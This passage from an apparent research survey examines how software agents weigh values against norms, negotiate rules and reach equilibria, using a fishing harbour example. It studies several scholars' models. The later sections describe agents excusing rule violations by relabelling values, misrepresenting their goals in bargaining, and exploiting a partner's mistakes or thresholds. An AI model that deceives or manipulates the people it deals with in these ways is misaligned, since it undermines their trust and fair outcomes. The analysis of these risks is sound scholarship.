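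A group of friends has a regular table every Friday, so the limit doesn't affect them until a new colleague joins them and the restaurant is full. The owner, who cares more about income than safety, lets in a few guests over the limit. Guests who put sustainability first stop coming if they find out about the meat, so the restaurant can lose customers over sustainability because of a limit meant for safety.

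Kammler and colleagues criticise BDI designs for taking too little account of context and of an agent's reasons for breaking a norm. They had not yet implemented their own architecture, so their restaurant example is an illustration, not a simulation result. Their test for breaking a norm depends on the values attached to the norm, not on the consequences of the particular violation, so as described it would treat two extra guests the same as fifty. They suggest adding other considerations, such as trust in the government, but these would not account for the violation's consequences.

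### Who sets the ordering?

The restaurant owner's ordering of values may be realistic, which is what a simulation needs, but an agent that acts in the world needs an ordering that other people can accept. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *Rules are Made to be Broken* (2016), treat software agents as proxies for humans, so an agent has the values of the person it represents, but they also want its ordering of those values to be acceptable to the society in which it acts. Bob's owner and the other fishers may disagree about which ordering is acceptable.

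Bench-Capon and Modgil propose drawing the ordering of values from court decisions, which often depend on a preference between values, and from stories that teach a moral. A program called AGATHA, for example, searches for the ordering that best explains a set of legal cases. They do not propose machine learning for this, because it finds common rules, while the decision to break a norm concerns exceptions. A single case from a high court can establish an exception.

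However, different stories can support different rankings of the same values. In Aesop's fable, the ant stores food all summer while the grasshopper sings, and in winter the ant refuses to share and the grasshopper starves. In the parable of the Prodigal Son, a father takes back a son who has wasted his inheritance. Bench-Capon and Modgil represent both stories with the same model, but justice comes before mercy in the fable and after it in the parable. A designer still has to choose between these rankings or find a compromise, such as helping once.

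A society's prevailing value ordering may also be bad. In their 2017 paper, Bench-Capon and Modgil describe a feudal society that ranks deference above justice, where the powerful live on food grown by the powerless. An agent that learned its values from this society's courts and hymns would learn that peasants should accept their low status.

They reply that several orderings can be acceptable without every ordering being acceptable. One test they cite is that an agent must not put its own lesser values above more important values of others, which would rule out letting someone die for one's own pleasure. But the test depends on how values are ranked. The feudal ordering ranks culture above bodily pleasure, so a lord who took the peasants' feast to pay for his music would pass the test.

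### Can an agent excuse any violation?

An agent could also keep an acceptable ordering of values and change the labels. Bench-Capon and Modgil's discussion of the ant shows how much the decision depends on those labels.

| Description of the ant's choice | What an acceptable ordering supports |
|---|---|
| Refusing serves the ant's pleasure, and giving saves the grasshopper's life | Giving food |
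| Refusing serves justice, because the grasshopper chose not to work | Refusing, if justice outranks the grasshopper's life |
| The ant enjoyed the singing, so the food is payment for it | Giving food, for the sake of justice |

The restaurant owner could similarly describe the extra guests as a kindness to a new colleague. Bench-Capon and Modgil answer that an opponent can challenge any such argument, including its claim that the action promotes the value. They also cite simulations in which norms collapse unless agents punish violations, which gives the label of justice some independent support.

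This answer works when somebody else can raise the challenge. An agent that decides alone supplies both the arguments and the objections, and a designer who wants a particular result can leave out the objections. Fixing the labels before the agent faces the choice would help. The harbour could also require Alice to record her ordering and factual assumptions whenever she broke a rule, so that Bob could check them afterwards.

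Sanctions also limit excuses, but they don't distinguish good violations from bad ones. Some, such as library fines, are a price that makes the violation acceptable to whoever issued the rule. Others are meant to deter violations, and may also deter the ambulance driver. An authority can waive the penalty for a justified violation, but only if it agrees with the violator about what was justified. Bench-Capon and Modgil point out that dissidents such as Gandhi and Mandela had no such agreement with the authorities.

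### What predictability is lost

A traffic rule is useful partly because it spares drivers from having to know each other's values. In the road example, the driver who pulls out relies on the other being less reckless. If both put progress first and each expects the other to stop, they collide. Giving every agent the same value ordering would not prevent this if that ordering put progress first. Bench-Capon and Modgil are also wary of a single ordering because it would impose the designer's morality on everyone. They suggest that some diversity helps agents fill different social roles.

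Regimentation is more predictable, and a designer can sometimes prove that a system will never reach a forbidden state. Bench-Capon and Modgil reply that such a proof covers only the situations in the model. Bollards at the park gates keep out all cars, but they also stop ambulances. Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that removing or punishing forbidden actions may be effective in a closed system simple enough to model completely.

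Cranefield and colleagues argue that values can make an agent easier to predict, because people's values are fairly stable and a few of them can explain decisions in many situations. A user would otherwise have to learn a separate rule for each situation. This is a good argument for a fixed ordering of values, but a weaker one for their own design, because an observer must also know how far each value currently is from its target. Without that information, Bob might not be able to predict whether Alice will take his spot tomorrow, even if he knows exactly what she cares about.

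An agent can recover some predictability by reasoning from values only when it has to. Kammler and colleagues' agents do this by following habits in familiar situations. Bench-Capon and Modgil take a similar idea from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought people should work through a hard moral question once and then keep the answer for reuse. After meeting enough obstacles, drivers could add an exception to the rule, such as "cross into the other lane to pass an obstacle if nothing is coming". Other drivers could then expect the manoeuvre, and making it would no longer break the rule.

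## Agreeing on norms when agents hold different values

Drivers can rely on an exception to a traffic rule only if other drivers accept it too. Similarly, a new harbour rule needs Bob's agreement, and Alice can use her estimate of his judgement to avoid proposing rules she expects him to reject.

### A simple negotiation

Suppose Alice and Bob can adopt any rules they both accept, and the existing rules stay in force if they fail to agree. Each has an acceptance threshold, $t_A$ or $t_B$, which is the lowest alignment that agent will settle for. A set of norms $N$ is worth proposing if

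$$\mathrm{Algn}^{A}_{N} \ge t_A \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Algn}^{A,B}_{N} \ge t_B$$

where each score combines all of an agent's values. A threshold should be at least the score of the existing rules, since an agent can always get that by refusing. It may be higher if the agent expects a better offer later.

At the fishery, the corrected prediction for the default rules gives these changes in the two agents' total scores:

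| Proposed rule | Alice's gain | Bob's gain, as she estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice always announces her spot first | 1.00 | 0 |
| A daily draw decides who announces | 0.25 | 1.37 |
| Bob always announces his spot first | -0.50 | 2.74 |

Alice would refuse the last rule, and Bob has no reason to accept the first. Only the draw makes both better off.

Alice is unsure of Bob's threshold, so she has to weigh her gain against the chance that he accepts. *Negotiating with other minds* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) calculates the value of an offer that the partner accepts with probability $p$ as $p$ times the value of the deal plus $1-p$ times the value of the default. If Alice gives Bob a 20% chance of accepting the rule that favours her and a 90% chance of accepting the draw, her expected gains are 0.20 and 0.225, so she should propose the draw. Bob then accepts, makes a counteroffer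 or withdraws, whichever he expects to be best for him. If he rejects the draw, Alice learns that she was probably wrong about his values or his threshold.

### Negotiating with Nova

*Nova* (Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021) presents an agent that negotiates over norms by revising the other side's latest offer. In the paper's example, a hospital and a government agency disagree about access to patients' records. The hospital cares more about privacy and the agency more about national security.

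A norm in Nova is a commitment, a prohibition or an authorisation. It names the party it applies to, the party on the other side, a condition and an action or result. The agent also has a private store of facts about values, such as that written consent is better than verbal consent for privacy but worse for patient safety in an emergency. It uses these facts to look for three kinds of revision:

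- **Changing the parties**, for example by authorising one officer instead of the whole agency.
- **Changing the condition or the action**, for example by allowing access only when there is a national security case.
- **Changing the type**, for example by turning an authorisation into a prohibition.

The agent gives each value a weight. A revision's score is the total weight of the values it serves better minus the total weight of those it serves worse. If the hospital gives privacy 0.7 and national security 0.3, restricting access to one officer scores 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4. The agent keeps only revisions with positive scores and links them into a graph of possible offers. An offer's score is the highest total along any path that leads to it.

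This requires neither a game tree nor a formula for measuring privacy. But a revision gets a value's full weight no matter how much it helps that value, so excluding one clerk from the records counts as much as excluding a thousand.

The agent starts with offers deep in the graph, which are the best for it, and moves to shallower ones as the deadline approaches. Among the highest-scoring offers at the chosen depth, it picks the one most similar to the other side's last offer. It accepts any offer that scores at least as high as the one it was about to make. The printed formula for the depth mistakenly multiplies the maximum depth by the share of time that has passed, when it should use the share remaining. An agent that followed the printed formula would start with its weakest demand and demand more as time passes.

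In a sample negotiation, the agency asks for unrestricted access and the hospital replies with a ban. The agency then offers to limit access to national security cases. The hospital agrees in principle but wants only one officer to have access.

### Nova against human negotiators

Aydoğan and colleagues asked 16 computer science students to negotiate for the agency, with software playing the hospital. Seven had the hard task of obtaining unrestricted access. The other nine could settle for access for one officer in national security cases. The students negotiated against both Nova and a baseline agent that conceded one step at a time, regardless of the time left, and chose randomly among offers at the same depth.

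| Average result | Hard task: Nova | Hard task: baseline | Easier task: Nova | Easier task: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of agreement for both sides (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Rounds (up to 20) | 8.71 | 11 | 8.56 | 9.78 |
| Participants' rating of the agreement (0 to 10) | 6.43 | 3.71 | 7.78 | 4.56 |
| Collaboration (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 3.21 | 4.78 | 3.33 |
| Transparency (1 to 7) | 4.86 | 4.71 | 4.78 | 4.00 |

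Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that Nova reaches better agreements, and reaches them faster, but neither difference is significant at the 95% level on either task. The p-values are 0.08 and 0.09 for quality, and 0.27 and 0.37 for speed. On each task, three students failed to reach any agreement with the baseline, which helps explain the baseline's low quality scores. The students' opinions are stronger evidence, at least on the easier task, where all three differences in Nova's favour are significant, though none is significant on the hard task.

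The students were told which outcomes to prefer, so the experiment did not test whether Nova can satisfy people's own values. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of Nova's timing from the effect of its more careful choice among offers.

Nova judges every offer by its own values and does not model the other side's. It relies on similarity to the last offer to make its proposals acceptable. This can mislead it, because a small change of wording may matter a great deal to the other side. For example, a rule that Alice announces first differs from a rule that Bob announces first by only one name. Alice could improve on Nova by choosing the candidate with the highest estimated alignment for Bob instead of the most similar one. Montes names negotiation over norms as a possible use of her method, but her thesis does not include a negotiating agent. Aydoğan and colleagues suggest instead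 that the agent disclose the values it prioritises and explain why it rejects an offer.

### How much Theory of Mind helps

De Weerd and colleagues used the board game Coloured Trails to test Theory of Mind in negotiation. Two players start at the centre of a board of 25 coloured tiles, each with four coloured chips and a goal tile hidden from the other player. Moving to a tile uses up a chip of its colour. Players earn 100 points for each step towards their goal, 500 for reaching it and 50 for each unused chip. They take turns proposing how to redistribute the chips until one accepts or withdraws, and each player loses a point every round. The hidden goal plays a similar role to Bob's values, since it determines which deals a player wants.

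A zero-order agent learns which kinds of offer its partner accepts without considering why. A first-order agent infers the partner's goal from the partner's offers. A second-order agent also considers what its own offers reveal about its goal.

| Agents | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Two zero-order agents | They can do well, but each gains by being more stubborn, and two completely stubborn agents never agree |
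| First-order and zero-order | They avoid a breakdown, but the zero-order agent can get the larger share by being stubborn |
| Second-order and first-order | They agree, and the second-order agent usually gets the larger share |
| Two second-order agents | They agree on shares of similar size |

The first-order agent did worse than one might expect because it saw that a small gain was better than no deal, and so it made the concessions. Theory of Mind also did not raise the highest total the two players could reach. Two zero-order agents that adjusted their offers at a moderate speed gained more than 400 points between them, a higher total than any pair of second-order agents reached. But that result was unstable, since either agent could gain more for itself by adjusting more slowly. Two second-order agents did not have this problem, because the behaviour that was best for each was also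 best for the pair.

In a further experiment, 27 students each played eight games against agents of each order. On average, they scored 60 points more than the zero-order agents and 50 points fewer than the first-order agents. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of the second-order agents. When the students faced a second-order agent, their offers looked more like second-order reasoning, although nobody had told them that the agents differed.

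The benefit of theory of mind also depends on whether past experience applies to the current negotiation. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) had two bidders each make a single offer to a third player, who could accept one or neither. All the players could see each other's goals. When the board and goals never changed, a first-order bidder facing a zero-order rival gained 16.8 points on average, compared with 14.8 for a zero-order bidder in the same position. When the board and goals were new every time, the first-order bidder gained 22.0 points and the zero-order bidder gained none. The zero-order bidder had learned nothing it could use on an unfamiliar board, so it asked for all the chips. Second- and third-order reasoning brought bidders further gains, but fourth-order reasoning did not, and the third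 order no longer benefited the player receiving the offers.

When a rule is untried, Alice is in a similar position to a bidder on an unfamiliar board. But she has to estimate Bob's values, while the simulated players knew how many points each goal was worth.

*Mind or Message?* (2026) describes a way to check whether negotiators, in this case language models, reach a bad deal because they misunderstand their partner. The researchers list every Pareto optimal deal, so they know how much value an agreement wasted. They also ask each negotiator what its partner would do if circumstances changed. The same test would suit Alice, since she could misjudge Bob and still reach a good agreement by luck.

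### Agreements that last once agents act

Once Alice and Bob have agreed on a rule, each still chooses how to behave under it. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, define a stable outcome in terms of values. With the norms fixed, a combination of strategies $e^*$ is an alignment equilibrium if no agent can raise its own alignment by changing only its own strategy:

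$$\mathrm{Algn}^{i}(e_i^*, e_{-i}^*) \ge \mathrm{Algn}^{i}(e_i, e_{-i}^*)$$

Here $e_i$ is any other strategy for agent $i$, and $e_{-i}^*$ stands for everyone else's strategies. The combination is also Pareto optimal if no other combination raises one agent's alignment without lowering another's. If the agents play one round and care only about their payoffs, an alignment equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

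Montes and Sierra apply this to ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as the earlier examples. They measure equality after each round as $1 - 4G$. They score personal gain as -1, -1/3, 1/3 or 1 when a player earns 0, 3, 6 or 9 in a round. In one version, each player cooperates with a fixed probability. In the other, Alice can react to the previous round, for example by copying Bob's last move (tit-for-tat).

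| Alice's value | Bob's value | Equilibrium if both play at random | Equilibrium if Alice can react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equality | Both cooperate equally often | Both cooperate |
| Personal gain | Personal gain | Neither cooperates | Neither cooperates |
| Personal gain | Equality | Neither cooperates | Neither cooperates |
| Equality | Personal gain | Neither cooperates | Both cooperate |

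The third row shows how two agents can get stuck in an outcome that is worse for one than mutual cooperation and no better for the other. If Alice wants only gain, she always defects, and Bob defects too to keep their incomes equal. Equality then scores 1 and her gain scores -1/3. If both cooperated, equality would still score 1 and her gain would rise to 1/3, but Alice could then gain even more by defecting.

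In the last row, Alice can solve this problem by reacting to what Bob does. If Bob cooperates with probability $q$ and she plays tit-for-tat, his average score for gain is about $(2q-1)/3$, which rises from $-1/3$ if he never cooperates to $1/3$ if he always does. A greedy Bob therefore cooperates with an egalitarian Alice.

Some of the equilibria that Montes and Sierra published are wrong. They state that two egalitarian players who choose at random are in equilibrium whenever they cooperate equally often. But if Bob cooperates 90% of the time, Alice scores about 0.78 for equality by doing the same and about 0.83 by always cooperating. Because they choose independently, matching his frequency leads them to make the same choice in only 82% of rounds, compared with 90% if she always cooperates. Montes and Sierra also list an equilibrium for two gain-seekers in which Alice plays tit-for-tat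 and Bob never cooperates, although Bob would gain by cooperating.

The paper does not establish when an alignment equilibrium exists, and it leaves taxes, fines and bans to future work. Extending the analysis to cover them would help Alice and Bob choose a rule, because they could compare the behaviour each proposal would make stable.

### Keeping norms and values together

Ajmeri and colleagues use a different notion of equilibrium for sociotechnical systems, in which people and organisations act together with software agents. A system is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms fit its members' values, so members can follow both. Alice and Bob could be in an alignment equilibrium under a rule they both dislike, because neither can improve matters alone, but they would not be in a value-norm equilibrium.

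A system can fall out of value-norm equilibrium because its members have different priorities, because its norms ignore some members' priorities, or because people discover what they care about only when they have to act. Ajmeri and colleagues propose two remedies. An organisation can revise its norms, and members can reflect on their values and perhaps change their order of importance. They name six problems that researchers would have to solve:

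- **Representation.** Norms are usually explicit, while values are often hidden in behaviour, so a program needs a common form in which to compare them.
- **Measurement.** A high rate of compliance may mean that people support a norm or that they fear punishment.
- **Tipping points.** Nobody knows how much misalignment leads members to abandon a norm, or when living under a norm changes their values.
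- **Timing.** Norms that change too slowly become irrelevant, but norms that change too quickly make coordination difficult.
- **Norm revision.** Existing methods mostly respond to low compliance or poor results, and not to a conflict with values.
- **Value reflection.** An agent needs to know when to reconsider its priorities and when to ask the person it represents.

The proposal contains no algorithm or experiment. Its two remedies also raise different concerns. If the harbour revises an unpopular rule, it responds to the fishers. If it instead encourages them to revise their values, it could reach equilibrium by persuading them to accept a bad rule. Alice should be especially cautious about revising her values because they come from her owner, and she has no authority to give up on equality just to make agreement easier. Ajmeri and colleagues consider near-equilibrium sufficient for a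 system to work well and accept that some disobedience may be desirable, so they do not always aim for perfect equilibrium.

### Bargaining or adding up

Instead of bargaining, the harbour could collect every agent's values, combine them and choose the norms that do best by the result. Sierra and colleagues allow for this by letting alignment combine the preferences of several agents as well as several values. One version gives each agent a weight $\lambda_i$ and maximises

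$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathrm{Algn}^{i}_{N}$$

With equal weights, the chosen rule is that Bob always announces, because it has the highest total gain (-0.50 + 2.74 = 2.24), compared with 1.62 for the draw and 1.00 for the rule that Alice always announces. But Alice is worse off under this rule than under the existing ones, so she would never accept it in a negotiation.

The winner also depends on the scale of the scores. Bob's achievement score ranges from -0.87 to +0.87 depending on who gets the better spot, while Alice's ranges only from 0.5 to 1. Suppose the harbour halved all of Bob's scores to correct for this. The totals would be 0.87 for the rule that Bob announces, 0.94 for the draw and 1.00 for the rule that Alice announces, so the winner would change to Alice's rule. Bargaining avoids this problem because each agent compares a proposal only with its own default. Halving both Bob's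 scores and his threshold would not change which rules he accepts.

The harbour could instead average the weights that agents give each value before scoring norms. But Alice and Bob might both give achievement a weight of 0.5 and mean different things by "achievement", so somebody would still have to choose a formula for their shared value.

When agents bargain, a veto protects each of two agents from a bad deal, but in a group of 200, one agent could block a rule that everyone else needs. People outside the negotiation have no veto, so Alice and Bob could agree on a rule that harms a third crew. Aggregation can include that crew and give extra weight to a minority. Ajmeri and colleagues want methods for combining values that are procedurally fair, transparent and hard to manipulate, but they list this as a research task. For Alice and Bob, bargaining is the better choice as long as the existing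 rules are a tolerable fallback for both. For a large harbour, it might be more workable to aggregate values but exclude any rule that leaves someone below a guaranteed minimum.

### Power, lies and exploitation

When agents negotiate, the one who does better under the default has more power because it needs a deal less. Under the existing rules, Alice earns 10 and Bob earns 5, so she can reject a deal and still earn more than he does. Both may sincerely prefer their agreement to the default, but that does not make the agreement fair if the default was unfair.

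An agent also has more bargaining power when it has alternatives. In the game with two bidders, each bidder gained 15.0 points on average when both were zero-order, and the player receiving the offers gained 21.4. When both bidders were second-order, each gained 14.4 and the receiver gained 28.1. De Weerd and colleagues explain that the second-order bidders created more value but had to give it away to beat each other's offers. Bob would get better terms from Alice if another harbour wanted his boat.

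An agent can also lie about what it wants. A second-order player in Coloured Trails may make offers that misrepresent its goal, exaggerating the value of the chips it holds and playing down those it needs. Suppose Bob falsely claims he will accept only a rule under which he always announces. Alice would lose 0.50 under that rule, so she would refuse even if she believed him, and both would miss the gains from the draw. Her default limits how much a lie can harm her, but it does not guarantee a deal. Under aggregation she would have no such protection, and Bob could change the result by reporting more extreme scores.

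An agent can also use accurate knowledge of someone's values against them. If Alice knows Bob's threshold, she can offer him just enough to reach it and keep the rest of the benefit. De Weerd and colleagues observed this in their bidders, which made offers only slightly better than the receiver's alternative. Alice can also exploit Bob's mistakes. If she wanted the race rule, for example, she would have a reason not to mention the travel costs she thinks he overlooks.

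The alignment function does not prevent Alice from manipulating Bob, since she can use the same estimate to make an honest proposal or a manipulative one. A designer could require Alice to correct any factual mistake that affects Bob's judgement, or have both agents disclose their values to a neutral mediator. The even split between two second-order agents in Coloured Trails suggests that giving Bob an equally good model of Alice would also help.
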